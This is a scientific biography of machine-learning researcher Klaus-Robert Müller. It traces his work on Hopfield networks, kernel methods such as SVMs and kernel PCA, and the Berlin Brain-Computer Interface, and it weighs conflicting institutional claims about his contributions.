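# Klaus-Robert Müller: a scientific biography, from kernel methods to TU Berlin and BIFOLD

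## Training in Karlsruhe and the career in outline

Klaus-Robert Müller (born 1964 in Karlsruhe) is a German physicist and computer scientist who holds the chair of machine learning at the Technische Universität (TU) Berlin. He also co-directs the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), a national AI research centre at TU Berlin and the Charité hospital. Most accounts of him start with his work on support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and brain-computer interfaces, which let brain signals control a device without muscle movement. Since about 2015 he has focused more on explainable AI, methods that show which parts of an input led a model to its output.

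Institutions that have honoured Müller describe his role in support vector machines differently. In its profile *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*, the German Research Foundation (DFG) writes that he and Vladimir Vapnik set out the principles of the method in the 1990s, which puts him among its inventors. The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities (BBAW), in its *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller* (2016), calls him a pioneer of the method, a description that would also fit someone who took up an existing method early and developed it. His earlier training was in neural networks.

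### Learning from examples

Machine learning methods derive a program's rule from example data instead of having a programmer write it by hand. Recognizing handwritten digits is a standard case. A programmer who tried to define a "7" in code would have to account for people who put a bar through it or curve the top. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies thousands of images, each labeled with the correct digit, and an algorithm adjusts a general-purpose formula until its outputs match the labels. The resulting rule is called a classifier because it assigns each input to one of several categories. A classifier can match every image it was adjusted on and still do badly on new ones, so it is judged by its test error, the share of unseen examples it gets wrong.

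A neural network is one such general-purpose formula, made of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a value that depends on the sum. Learning means changing the weights. In a feedforward network, numbers pass only from input to output. Other designs contain loops, so each unit's output affects it again through its neighbours.

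### The Karlsruhe thesis

Müller studied physics at the University of Karlsruhe from 1984 to 1989 and, according to TU Berlin, received a diploma in mathematical physics. He stayed on for a doctorate in computer science, which he completed in 1992. The two subjects overlapped at the time, because physicists were among those working on neural networks.

His 141-page thesis was *Spärlich verbundene neuronale Netze und ihre Anwendung* (1994; "Sparsely connected neural networks and their application"). The Munich publisher Oldenbourg printed it two years after the degree, as number 218 in the report series of the GMD, the national computer science research centre, which Müller had since joined. Library catalogues index it under neural network, associative memory and learning.

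An associative memory retrieves a whole stored pattern from a damaged or partial copy. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) treats the Hopfield network as the standard model of such a memory. As Musacchio (2024) explains in *Understanding Hebbian learning in Hopfield networks*, each unit is either on (+1) or off (−1) and has a weighted connection to every other unit. To store a set of patterns, one raises the weight between two units for each pattern in which they agree and lowers it for each in which they differ. The weight between units i and j is the sum of ξᵢξⱼ over all stored patterns, divided by N, where N is the number of units and ξᵢ is the state of unit i in a pattern. To recall a pattern, one sets the units to the damaged copy and then lets each unit repeatedly switch to the sign of its weighted input. Ideally, the network settles into the stored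 original.

Photographs are difficult for this network. When the network is in one stored pattern, each unit's input is the correct value plus a disturbance from all the other patterns, whose size depends on how much the patterns overlap. Random patterns hardly overlap, so the disturbance is small. Photographs of real scenes resemble one another, and neighbouring points within each picture tend to be alike, so the disturbances add up and recall fails. A second difficulty is that the number of connections grows with the square of the number of units.

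In *Sparsely Connected Hopfield Networks for the Recognition of Correlated Pattern Sets*, Stiefvater and colleagues (1993) simulated a network of 12,288 units on natural video images. Full connection would have meant linking about 75 million pairs. They instead removed connections, a step they call dilution, and used a statistical analysis of the images to decide which neighbours each unit should keep. They related dilution to learning, because a connection with weight zero has the same effect as no connection, so choosing which connections to remove already fits the network to the data. Earlier tests had often used random patterns with correlations built in by rule, so using the correlations already present in natural images made the test more realistic.

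The citation index lists that article under Stiefvater "et al." Müller's own part is easier to see in *Associative storage and retrieval of highly correlated natural pattern sets* (1993), a conference paper on the same problem from the same year, with Müller as first author and Stiefvater and Janssen as co-authors. The title, keywords and dates all suggest that the thesis covered the same ground, so these papers are a reasonable guide to it, though some of the experiments may be later than the degree.

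The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Klaus-Robert Müller*, an entry in an online database of doctoral advisors that accepts corrections from readers, names Wolfram Menzel as his thesis supervisor. No other record confirms or contradicts this. Some online summaries of Müller's career list Vapnik and the Japanese mathematical engineer Shun'ichi Amari as his "academic advisors", but they almost certainly did not supervise his doctorate. Müller joined Amari's laboratory two years after the degree. The detailed list of posts in the Leopoldina's *Professor Dr Klaus-Robert Müller*, his entry at Germany's national academy of sciences, includes no stay with Vapnik, and a biographical note from 1997 presents support vector methods as a recent addition to Müller's interests. Both men may well have been mentors in a looser sense.

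### Berlin, Illinois and Tokyo

From 1992 to 1994 Müller was a postdoctoral fellow at GMD FIRST, the GMD's Berlin institute for computer architecture and software technology. There he began to assemble the Intelligent Data Analysis group, which he led for more than a decade. In 1994 he visited the Beckman Institute at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. TU Berlin's biography omits this visit, but the Leopoldina lists it, and Müller thanked his host, Klaus Schulten, in print. He then worked in Amari's laboratory at the University of Tokyo from 1994 to 1995 on a European Community fellowship. Amari had published on learning in networks of adjustable units as early as 1967 and had founded information geometry, which treats families of probability distributions as curved spaces and uses distances and angles in those spaces to study statistics.

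Among other problems, the Tokyo group studied when to stop training a network. During training, the error on the training examples keeps falling. The error on new examples usually falls too at first, but it can later rise because the weights begin to fit accidents of the training examples. This is called overtraining. The usual remedy is early stopping, in which researchers hold back part of the data, check the network against it during training, and stop where the error on the held-back part is lowest. They call this check cross-validation. Its drawback is that the held-back examples no longer help to set the weights.

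In *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation* (1997), Amari, Murata and colleagues asked whether early stopping justifies holding back data to decide when to stop, and how much to hold back. They analysed the case where examples greatly outnumber the network's m adjustable parameters and where a network of the same design generated the data. For large m the best share to hold back is 1/√(2m), or 7% for a network with 100 parameters. Even with that split, the network ends up slightly worse than one trained to the end on all the data. In their geometric argument, the weights move late in training towards their final values along a nearly straight line, and the ideal values lie a short distance from the end of that line, in a random direction. Half the time the path is still getting closer to the ideal when it ends, so stopping early gains nothing. In the other half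 the path passes its closest point before the end, but in a space of many dimensions it runs almost at right angles to the direction of the ideal, so the gain is tiny. Stopping at the perfect moment would reduce the error only about as much as removing half of one of the m parameters. Simulations with 108 parameters agreed with the theory when there were more than roughly thirty examples per parameter. With fewer examples early stopping helped a great deal, and Amari and colleagues conceded that real data sets are often that small. Early stopping therefore remained good advice for most users at the time, who now had a better idea of how little data to set aside.

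Müller is the third of five authors. The geometry is very much in Amari's style, but Müller is the first author of a companion study of learning curves by simulation, published in 1996. An earlier conference version, Amari, Murata and colleagues' *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, acknowledges computing time on parallel machines in Urbana and Bonn. Together, these details suggest that Müller did much of the numerical work, though neither paper states who did what. Noboru Murata, the second author, in turn spent 1995 to 1996 as a visiting researcher at GMD FIRST.

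### Posts since 1995

Müller returned to Berlin in 1995 and has been based there since. The table lists his main posts and omits shorter or secondary ones, such as a research professorship at the German Institute for Economic Research from 2007 to 2011.

| Years | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2008 | Head of the Intelligent Data Analysis group | GMD FIRST, Berlin (Fraunhofer FIRST from 2001) |
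| 1999–2006 | Associate professor, jointly with GMD; full professor from 2003 | University of Potsdam |
| since 2006 | Professor of machine learning | TU Berlin |
| since 2012 | Distinguished professor | Korea University, Seoul |
| since 2020 | Co-director | BIFOLD, Berlin |

The first three rows overlap. Müller led the group at FIRST throughout his years at Potsdam and for two years after he took the Berlin chair, so work from that period can belong to both a university and a research institute. Berlin Science Week's *Klaus-Robert Müller* lists him as director of BIFOLD from 2021, while the Leopoldina gives 2020.

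The records disagree about when Müller began at Potsdam. According to the DFG, he accepted a post there in 2003. TU Berlin dates a joint associate professorship of GMD and the University of Potsdam to 1999 and the full professorship to 2003. Google Research's *Klaus-Robert Müller* and the Leopoldina both list him as a professor at Potsdam from 1999 to 2006. BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller* also supports the 1999 date, but it reuses TU Berlin's wording and should not count as an independent source.

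The year 1999 is much better supported, and the DFG's date makes sense if its short account skips the associate professorship. The Mathematics Genealogy Project also lists Gunnar Rätsch as receiving his doctorate at Potsdam under Müller in 2001. This is only a hint that Müller was a professor there by then, because the same database lists Sebastian Mika as graduating under him at TU Berlin in 2002, four years before Müller held a chair there.

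Sources disagree on the titles of the two Potsdam professorships. The Leopoldina gives "Neural Networks and Time Series" for 1999 to 2003 and "Neuroinformatics" for 2003 to 2006, while the Berlin science organisation Falling Walls reverses the order. Other online biographies repeat the Falling Walls sentence almost word for word, so they probably share a single origin and don't confirm it independently. The Leopoldina's order also fits his research better. The biographical note that accompanied the 1997 paper by Amari and colleagues lists time-series analysis among the subjects he had already worked on, whereas his project on brain signals came later. The Leopoldina's version is therefore more likely, but only an appointment record from the University of Potsdam could confirm it.

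## Support vector machines and kernel PCA at GMD FIRST

When Müller returned from Tokyo in 1995, he had published mainly on neural networks and time series. Over the next few years, his group at GMD FIRST took up kernel methods, whose best-known example is the support vector machine (SVM). Most of the large claims about his place in machine learning are based on work from this period.

### The widest margin

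In its simplest form, an SVM is a classifier that separates two categories with a flat boundary. The boundary is a line if each example consists of two numbers, a plane if it consists of three, and the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane if it consists of more. Many such boundaries may separate the training examples without error. The SVM uses the one with the widest margin, the empty strip between the categories. New examples usually differ a little from the training examples, so a boundary that passes close to a training example is more likely to misclassify new examples similar to it.

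The boundary consists of all points x for which w·x + b = 0, where w is a list of weights and b is a single number. The dot product w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. If we scale w and b so that w·x + b equals +1 and −1 at the nearest examples on the two sides, the strip is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The widest margin therefore comes from the shortest w that keeps every training example out of the strip. Real categories often overlap, so in 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vladimir Vapnik, of AT&T's research laboratories in New Jersey, published a "soft margin" version that allows some violations but penalizes them.

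The best w is a weighted sum of training examples, and usually only a few of them have nonzero weights. These are the support vectors, which lie on the edge of the strip, inside it, or on the wrong side of it. Deleting all the other examples would not move the boundary. To classify a new example, the program takes its dot product with each support vector, adds up the weighted results and b, and checks the sign. The calculation uses the examples only in dot products, which a kernel can replace.

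### Kernels and feature space

No straight line can separate the points inside a circle of radius r around the origin from those outside it. But a flat plane can separate them if we replace each point (x₁, x₂) with the triple (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). The first two entries add up to r² for points on the circle, so the circle now lies in a plane, with the inside points on one side and the outside points on the other. A flat boundary in this space of triples, called a feature space, corresponds to a curved one in the original space.

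A kernel gives the dot product in feature space without computing the triples. For this feature space the kernel is k(x,y) = (x·y)². If x = (1,2) and y = (3,1), their dot product is 3 + 2 = 5, so the kernel gives 25. Mapping the points into feature space first gives (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2), whose dot product is also 9 + 4 + 12 = 25. The two methods agree for every pair of points.

The saving is trivial with two coordinates but enormous with images. A 16×16-pixel image has 256 coordinates, and a classifier that takes into account how pixels vary together in groups of five needs the product of every possible choice of five pixels. In *Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem*, Schölkopf, Smola and Müller (1998) put the number of such products at about 10¹⁰. The kernel (x·y)⁵ gives the dot product in that feature space after 256 multiplications, a sum and a fifth power.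 Other kernels, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian exp(−‖x−y‖²/2σ²), correspond to infinite-dimensional feature spaces. Some functions of two inputs have no matching feature space, and Mercer's theorem, from functional analysis, gives conditions under which one exists.

### Kernel PCA

Bernhard Schölkopf, then at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, wrote the 1998 paper with Alexander Smola and Müller, who were at GMD FIRST. They applied kernels to principal component analysis (PCA), a much older technique that uses no category labels. PCA finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. A few of these directions, called components, often capture most of the structure in the data. They are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, meaning that the matrix stretches or shrinks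 them without turning them. The stretching factor for each direction, called its eigenvalue, equals the variance along that direction.

Ordinary PCA finds only straight directions. Kernel PCA looks for straight directions in feature space, which can follow curves in the original data. A covariance matrix with 10¹⁰ rows would be hopeless to compute, but any component V with nonzero variance is a weighted sum of the training examples as they appear in feature space. With M examples there are only M weights to find. If α is the list of these weights, the procedure has five steps:

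1. Build the M×M matrix K, whose entry in row i and column j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ).
2. Centre K, because PCA measures variation around the mean. From each entry, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole matrix. This has the same effect as subtracting the mean in feature space, which one cannot compute directly.
3. Solve Mλα = Kα with the centred K. Each solution α describes one component, and λ is the variance along it.
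4. Normalise each α so that Mλ(α·α) = 1, which gives V a length of 1.
5. To find a new point's value on the component, compute its kernel with every training example, centre these numbers in the same way, multiply each by its weight αᵢ and add them up.

The two points from the earlier example can illustrate the full kernel PCA calculation. The kernel matrix K has 25 and 100 on its diagonal and 25 off the diagonal. Centring changes the diagonal entries to 18.75 and the others to −18.75. The only nonzero eigenvalue is 37.5, and the normalised weights are about 0.115 and −0.115, which give the points the values 4.33 and −4.33. These values differ by 8.66, the distance between the two triples in feature space. This is the correct result because two points vary only along the line between them.

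### The postal digit test

Schölkopf and colleagues tried kernel PCA on 9,298 images of handwritten digits from envelopes in Buffalo, New York, setting aside 2,007 for testing. To save computation, they built the kernel matrix K from 3,000 of the training images. They then trained a linear SVM, which has a flat boundary, on the extracted components. They varied the number of components from 32 to 2,048 and the degree of the kernel (how many pixels each product combines) from 1, which is ordinary PCA, to 7.

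| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear SVM on the pixels | 8.9% |
| Ordinary PCA, then linear SVM (best result) | 8.6% |
| Early convolutional network (1989) | 5.0% |
| Nonlinear SVM on the pixels | 4.0% |
| Kernel PCA, then linear SVM (best result) | 4.0% |

Kernel PCA improved on ordinary PCA by using a higher degree and more components. With 128 components each, raising the degree from 1 to 5 cut the error from 8.6% to 5.8%. Unlike ordinary PCA, kernel PCA can also extract more components than there are pixels, and using up to 2,048 components reduced the error to 4.0%.

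That figure is slightly optimistic because it is the lowest of 46 combinations, all scored on the same test images. The effect is small, since every degree from 3 to 7 gave between 4.0% and 4.4% with 2,048 components. The lead over the convolutional network, a neural network designed for images, is less solid because it amounts to about 20 test images and the network's result was already several years old. However, the network's designers had built in knowledge about handwriting, whereas kernel PCA used none and extracted its components without the digit labels.

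Kernel PCA only matched the nonlinear SVM, so there was little reason to switch to it for reading postcodes. The result mattered more as evidence that kernels could be useful outside SVMs, in a method that learns without labels. Kernel PCA also needs only standard linear algebra, whereas training a neural network for the same purpose can get stuck in a poor solution and requires the user to fix the number of components in advance.

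Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledged several limits of kernel PCA. The matrix K has a row and a column for every example, so it becomes unwieldy with very large samples. Some components have no preimage, meaning no point in the original space corresponds to them. The triple (1, 1, 0), for example, has no preimage because its first two entries require x₁ and x₂ to be 1 or −1, while its third requires one of them to be zero. Missing preimages make components hard to interpret and complicate the reconstruction of an image from a few of them. Choosing the best kernel for a task remained an open problem, and they had not yet compared kernel PCA directly with other nonlinear methods.

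### Forecasting, Fisher's discriminant and the 2001 survey

Müller's own background shows more clearly in *Predicting time series with support vector machines* (1997), a forecasting paper on which he is first author and Vapnik is one of five co-authors. Müller, Smola and colleagues used SVMs to predict numbers instead of categories. Such a model needs a loss function, a rule for how heavily to penalise each error during training, and they tried two. Vapnik's ε-insensitive loss ignores any error smaller than a chosen size ε and penalises larger errors only for the amount above ε. Huber's loss grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few extreme readings cannot dominate the fit.

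They compared these SVMs with radial basis function networks, which build a prediction from many overlapping bumps. One test used the Mackey-Glass equation, a standard source of irregular series, with two types of added noise. The other used set D from the Santa Fe competition, a well-known forecasting contest, where the SVM improved on the best known result by 29%, a large margin but on a single series. *SVR Tutorial*, a guide to support vector regression, lists the paper among the early successes in prediction. Its bibliography also includes other groups' regression work from the same year, so Müller's group was one of several working in this area early on.

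The group next applied kernels to Fisher's discriminant, a classical method for separating two categories. PCA ignores labels, so the direction of greatest variation may be useless for telling categories apart. Fisher's discriminant looks for the direction along which the two category means are far apart compared with the spread inside each category. It maximises (m₁ − m₂)²/(s₁² + s₂²), where m₁ and m₂ are the means along a direction and s₁² and s₂² measure the spreads. Sebastian Mika, Gunnar Rätsch, Jason Weston, Schölkopf and Müller published a kernel version in 1999. As in kernel PCA, the direction is a weighted sum of training examples in feature space, so the calculation needs only kernel values. Boley notes in *Fisher Discriminant Analysis with Kernels*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, that the solution can be written as a direct formula and that results were often competitive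 with SVMs.

Two years later Müller, Mika, Rätsch, Koji Tsuda and Schölkopf brought these methods together in a 21-page survey, *An Introduction to Kernel-Based Learning Algorithms* (2001). It starts with Vapnik–Chervonenkis theory, which relates a classifier's likely error on new data to how flexible its set of possible rules is. It then covers SVMs, the kernel Fisher discriminant and kernel PCA, with practical advice and applications to character recognition and DNA analysis. All three methods use the same recipe, which is to take a method that uses the data only through dot products and make it nonlinear with a kernel. In *Lernen mit Kernen* ("Learning with kernels"), Schölkopf, Müller and Smola considered this recipe more important than any one algorithm.

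### Who deserves credit for the SVM

The DFG's statement that Müller and Vapnik set out the principles of SVMs in the 1990s is hard to reconcile with Müller's own papers. In 1998 Schölkopf and colleagues, including Müller, credited the kernel method to Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer (1964). They attributed the linear classifier that SVMs extend to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1974), and its combination with kernels to Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992). Müller was then finishing a thesis on neural networks. In their acknowledgements, they also thanked Vapnik for introducing Schölkopf and Smola to kernels during joint work on SVMs. They did not include Müller in that sentence, which suggests that the idea reached the Berlin group through his younger colleagues.

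The strongest claim is a heading in BIFOLD's *Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz Prize awarded to Klaus-Robert Müller*, which presents him as the inventor of one of the most prominent methods in pattern recognition. The text below it makes a weaker claim, that Müller and his group laid the foundations of SVMs in close work with his mentor Vapnik at AT&T Bell Labs. None of the career records lists a post at Bell Labs, but he may have visited. TU Berlin's *Forschungspreis der Alcatel SEL Stiftung geht an Klaus-Robert Müller* (2006) mentions several research stays between 1994 and 1997 and names only Illinois and Tokyo as examples. The 1997 forecasting paper is firmer evidence that Müller and Vapnik worked together, but it appeared five years after the SVM was introduced.

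In the same 2006 press release, TU Berlin described Müller as "maßgeblich beteiligt" (substantially involved) in the development of SVMs. This fits the papers much better, if "development" includes extending an existing method. In *Berliner Wissenschaftspreis des Regierenden Bürgermeisters für TU-Professor Klaus-Robert Müller* (2014), the university credited him with establishing the technology as an industry standard. SVMs did spread widely in industry, but TU Berlin did not connect any particular use to his work.

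Müller's group can fairly claim a large part in turning kernels from a feature of SVMs into a general tool. But Schölkopf and colleagues wrote in their kernel PCA paper that the general principle was already known, citing a private communication from Christopher Burges, and that researchers had made little use of it outside SVMs. The paper changed that, and kernel versions of many other older algorithms followed within a few years. Schölkopf is its first author, and kernel PCA is also part of his doctoral thesis. The foreword to his *Support vector learning* (1997) attributes much of the SVM's popularity to him.

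Some online biographies say that Müller supervised both Schölkopf and Smola as members of his research group. Smola's membership is clear from the 1998 paper, which gives GMD FIRST as his address. The evidence for Schölkopf is more mixed. In that paper he thanks the institute for its hospitality during two visits, which suggests he was a guest. But in *Prior Knowledge in Support Vector Kernels*, a paper with Simard, Smola and Vapnik, he used a GMD FIRST e-mail address, and his *Support vector learning* (1997) appeared in the same GMD report series as Müller's thesis.

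Schölkopf received his doctorate from TU Berlin in 1997 and Smola received his there in 1998 with the thesis *Learning with kernels*, both before Müller held any professorship. Biographies of Schölkopf name Stefan Jähnichen and Vapnik as his doctoral advisers. Müller most likely guided both men's daily work for part of this time as head of the group, without being Schölkopf's official adviser. It is less certain who formally supervised Smola.

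### Kernel methods today

Kernel methods are still widely taught and remain practical for small and medium-sized data sets. Their main handicap, which Schölkopf and colleagues pointed out in 1998, is the size of the kernel matrix K. With 3,000 examples, K has nine million entries, but with a million examples it has a trillion. Approximations help, and an early one was to build K from a subset of the postal images. Deep neural networks need no such matrix. They also learn useful features from the data, whereas the user of a standard kernel method chooses the feature space beforehand.

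The Leopoldina says Müller's work on SVMs provided a key basis for today's deep learning. This is doubtful if taken literally, because deep networks descend from the neural networks that SVMs competed with. BIFOLD's 2025 prize announcement still ranks SVMs among the most prominent theoretical developments in machine learning, but its examples of Müller's later work include a transformer (a type of deep network) for quantum chemistry, and it describes none of his 2025 results as a kernel method.

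## The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface

By the early 2000s Müller's group at FIRST was also applying machine learning to brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which are meant mainly for people who can communicate little or not at all because of paralysis. The group used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. EEG requires no surgery, but the tissue between brain and electrode smears the signals together. *Optimizing Spatial Filters for Robust EEG Single-Trial Analysis* (Blankertz, Tomioka and colleagues, 2008) cites a simulation in which only half the signal at each electrode came from sources within 3 cm. The useful signals also differ from person to person and, in the same person, from day to day.

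Users of earlier BCIs practised for weeks or months until they could raise and lower one EEG feature at will, which the designers had chosen in advance. The Berlin group's principle was instead "let the machine learn". Its users imagine moving a hand or foot, which most people can do without practice, and a program learns to recognise these imagined movements in their EEG. It learns from a calibration, a recording of the user's labelled brain signals made beforehand.

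Benjamin Blankertz is the first author of most of the project's main papers. Gabriel Curio came from the neurology department of the Charité hospital. Guido Dornhege extended the central algorithm to more than two kinds of movement, and Matthias Krauledat later led the work on reusing old calibrations. Müller is fourth of five authors on the main 2007 paper and last on its 2008 successor, where the head of a group is often listed.

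### From imagined movement to cursor

When a limb is at rest, the brain area that controls it produces a rhythm of about 10 cycles per second. The rhythm weakens when the person moves that limb or only imagines moving it. The hand areas lie about 6 cm from the head's midline, each on the side opposite the hand it controls, and the foot areas lie near the top of the head. The location where the rhythm weakens therefore indicates which limb the person is moving or imagining moving.

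*The non-invasive Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Dornhege and colleagues, 2007) describes a calibration in which a screen prompted the user every five or six seconds to imagine moving the left hand, the right hand or the right foot, until there were 140 examples of each. The program later used only the two movements it could tell apart best. A band-pass filter kept only a chosen range of frequencies, usually within 7 to 30 cycles per second. The variance of the remaining signal measured the strength of the rhythm.

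The next step, common spatial patterns (CSP), deals with the smearing. It combines all the electrodes into one signal, using a list of weights w with one entry per electrode. The weights should make the combined signal strong during one imagined movement and weak during the other, so CSP maximises the ratio of variances

(wᵀΣ₁w) / (wᵀΣ₂w),

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices of the filtered EEG during the two movements. At a maximum the derivative is zero, which gives Σ₁w = λΣ₂w. This is a generalised eigenvalue problem, a relative of the one in kernel PCA, and λ is the ratio itself. Solutions with the largest λ give signals that are strong during movement 1, and solutions with the smallest λ give signals that are strong during movement 2.

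A made-up example with two electrodes shows why this helps. Electrode A picks up a hand rhythm and an unrelated rhythm from the visual cortex, while electrode B picks up only the visual rhythm. The visual rhythm always has variance 9. The hand rhythm has variance 4 when the person imagines moving a foot and 1 when they imagine moving the hand. The variances at electrode A are therefore 13 and 10, a ratio of only 1.3. The weights (1, −1) subtract B from A, which leaves only the hand rhythm and raises the ratio to 4, the largest λ in the eigenvalue problem.

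The program keeps two to six such combined signals and takes the logarithm of each one's variance over a few seconds. A linear classifier, Fisher's discriminant without a kernel, turns these numbers into a single output. During use, the program recalculates this output every 40 milliseconds from the most recent half-second to second of EEG and uses it to move a cursor. The experimenter still checked the choice of frequencies, discarded combinations that made no anatomical sense, and adjusted the cursor's centring and sensitivity by hand, because the brain signals changed once users had a cursor to watch.

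A group in Graz introduced CSP to BCIs in 2000, as Blankertz and colleagues acknowledge. In the Graz group's feedback test, two of three experienced users performed at chance level in their first session. The Berlin group fitted more of the system to each person and showed that it could then work on the first day.

### Ten colleagues and fourteen newcomers

The 2007 study tested ten men, all staff of the institutions involved, eight of whom had used a BCI before. They steered a cursor to the left or right edge of a screen (or up and down, if that suited the chosen movements) and guided a falling ball into one of three baskets. Nine gained control, with a median accuracy of 91.7% in the cursor task. The tenth did not reach the cursor task because the program could not tell any two of his imagined movements apart.

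Accuracy alone says little about how useful a BCI is, since a user might need ten seconds per decision. The group therefore also reported the information rate. With N equally likely choices and a probability p of hitting the right one, each decision carries

log₂N + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(N − 1)) bits.

With two choices, a perfectly accurate decision carries 1 bit of information and a random guess carries none. A decision carries 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy but only 0.12 at 70%. At twenty decisions a minute, the rate is therefore 10.6 bits per minute at 90% accuracy and 2.4 at 70%, a drop of more than three quarters.

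The best performer in the 2007 study missed 2% of 200 targets while making one decision every 2.1 seconds, a rate of about 24 bits a minute. The nine successful users averaged 12.8 bits a minute on their best cursor task. The basket game was much harder, and three of the nine stayed below 1 bit a minute. In a related study of six people by Blankertz, Dornhege and colleagues (2006), one user wrote freely with a "mental typewriter" at 4.5 to 8 letters a minute, including corrections. This was very slow for typing but fast for a BCI without implants at the time.

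Colleagues who had helped develop the system were a favourable group to test. In *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, Blankertz, Losch and colleagues (2008) repeated the cursor test with seven women and seven men from outside the laboratories who had never used a BCI. Eight of the fourteen exceeded 84% accuracy in their first session, and four more exceeded 70%, the level researchers commonly treat as the minimum for using a program such as a speller. One stayed near chance at 54%, and one produced no signals that the program could tell apart.

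Several checks support the group's explanation of these results. Accuracy did not rise significantly during the session, so the users had probably not learned to adapt to the machine. Small muscle movements did not explain the successes, since the only person whose accuracy went up with muscle activity was the one who performed near chance. When the group re-ran the analysis with the same fixed frequencies for everyone, CSP did about as well as two fixed pairs of electrodes. It did clearly better only when each person had their own frequency range.

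For comparison, the Graz researchers had earlier used just two pairs of electrodes to test 99 visitors at an exhibition, and more than 57% of them stayed below 70% accuracy. The exhibition was noisy and the sessions were short, so the difference in results overstates the advantage of the Berlin method.

### Less calibration, then none

According to the Leopoldina, Müller's team cut the calibration time of BCIs from hours to less than 20 minutes. This confuses calibration with user training. Older systems needed hours to train the user, and the machine-learning approach added calibration as a new step, as Blankertz and colleagues pointed out in 2008. The 2007 paper gives 20 minutes for calibration, but its 420 examples at 5.5 seconds each add up to nearly 40. Twenty minutes is still realistic for everyday use. In the 2008 analysis, about 40 examples per movement were sufficient, which would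 take 11 minutes for three movements.

Krauledat, Tangermann and colleagues (2008), in *Towards Zero Training for Brain-Computer Interfacing*, tried to reuse what the system had learned about a person on earlier days. They collected the sets of CSP weights from all of a user's past sessions and measured the similarity of any two sets by the angle between them. Sets that recurred in nearly the same form were likely to reflect something stable about that person's brain. The program selected six of these as prototypes, added six sets calculated from all the old data combined, and trained a classifier on the old recordings before the user arrived.

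Six experienced users, all members of the department, then completed eleven runs of 100 trials in a day. The team used the first three runs, made with the prepared classifier, to calibrate a new one, then alternated the two in random order without telling the users which was active. The new classifier worked better for three people, the prepared one worked better for one, and two did about equally well with either. Krauledat and colleagues found no significant difference overall, though a test on six people could easily miss a moderate one. The method still needed 20 trials with known targets before every run to re-centre the output. Without them, one user's prepared classifier would have been right only about half the time. The method saves time for regular users but doesn't help newcomers, because it requires data from past sessions.

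Kindermans, Schreuder and colleagues (2014), in *True Zero-Training Brain-Computer Interfacing*, removed the calibration altogether, but for a BCI based on attention to sounds rather than imagined movements. Users sat inside a ring of six loudspeakers, each with its own tone, and silently counted one tone while ignoring the others. The brain responds slightly differently to a tone the person attends to. One selection took 90 tones, 15 from each speaker, and two selections picked one of 36 letters and symbols.

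A classifier can learn here without labels because the task rules out almost every wrong labelling. The user attends to one speaker throughout, so the 90 tones have only six possible labellings, instead of the 2⁹⁰ there would be if each tone could independently be a target or not. The classifier starts with random weights, estimates how likely each of the six is, refits the weights to those estimates, and repeats. As more selections come in, it can also correct letters it got wrong earlier.

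Ten healthy people each wrote three texts of 15 symbols with this method and three with an ordinary calibrated classifier. To make the test hard, the team reset the self-taught classifier to random weights before every text.

| Method | Correct selections | Correct symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught, as the user wrote | 67% | 52% |
| Self-taught, after re-analysis at the end | 80% | 69% |
| With calibration | 92% | 86% |

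Guessing would get 17% of selections right. Half-correct text is hard to read, but a calibration of the same length produces no text. When Kindermans and colleagues joined each person's recordings into one long simulated session, the classifier that learned without calibration caught up with the calibrated one after about 20 selections. Near the end it did better than the calibrated one, which could not adapt as the signals changed. Spelling a single symbol still took more than half a minute of tones. The study included no patients who cannot concentrate through a calibration, the group that would gain most.

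The Leopoldina credits Müller's team with the "zero-training paradigm", in which the system learns by itself during use. The reuse of old sessions and the loudspeaker design came from Berlin, but Pieter-Jan Kindermans brought the label-free algorithm from Ghent University, having published it with two co-authors in 2012. The 2014 study is better described as a collaboration, with Müller fourth of five authors and Michael Tangermann last.

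### Severely paralysed patients

The Leopoldina also says that severely paralysed patients in one study could communicate faster with this technology than with muscle-based systems. It doesn't name the study, but the description fits Höhne, Holz and colleagues (2014), in *Motor Imagery for Severely Motor-Impaired Patients*. Four patients each had one session of preliminary recordings and up to five with feedback. They played the board game Connect Four using two commands, "next column" and "drop the piece". Two of them were locked in, with almost no voluntary movement left.

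Three of the four gained control significantly better than chance. Two of these played full games against a computer and won five of nine, where random play would win about one in ten. However, both could already use a keyboard and communicated far faster that way.

The claim about speed rests on the fourth patient. He could communicate only by pressing a button with his thumb, which took 5 to 20 seconds, typically 12, and sometimes failed entirely. When the screen told him which movement to attempt, the BCI could distinguish his intention after one to three seconds, and it reached up to 90% accuracy. This is remarkable for a man who had not moved his feet in more than nine years, but it concerns one patient following instructions. Höhne and colleagues could not show that he had reliable control when he chose his own moves, partly because he tired quickly and could rarely tell them what he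 had intended. The Leopoldina therefore overstates the evidence by using the plural "patients" and the word "communicate".

### When the interface fails

The remaining locked-in patient gained no control, and he had also failed with a different BCI more than ten years earlier. Healthy people can fail too, as one man did in the 2007 study. He showed almost no resting rhythm over the movement areas, and moving his limbs instead of imagining the movement made no difference. Researchers first called such failure "BCI illiteracy". The Berlin group later preferred "BCI inefficiency", which places the fault in the system.

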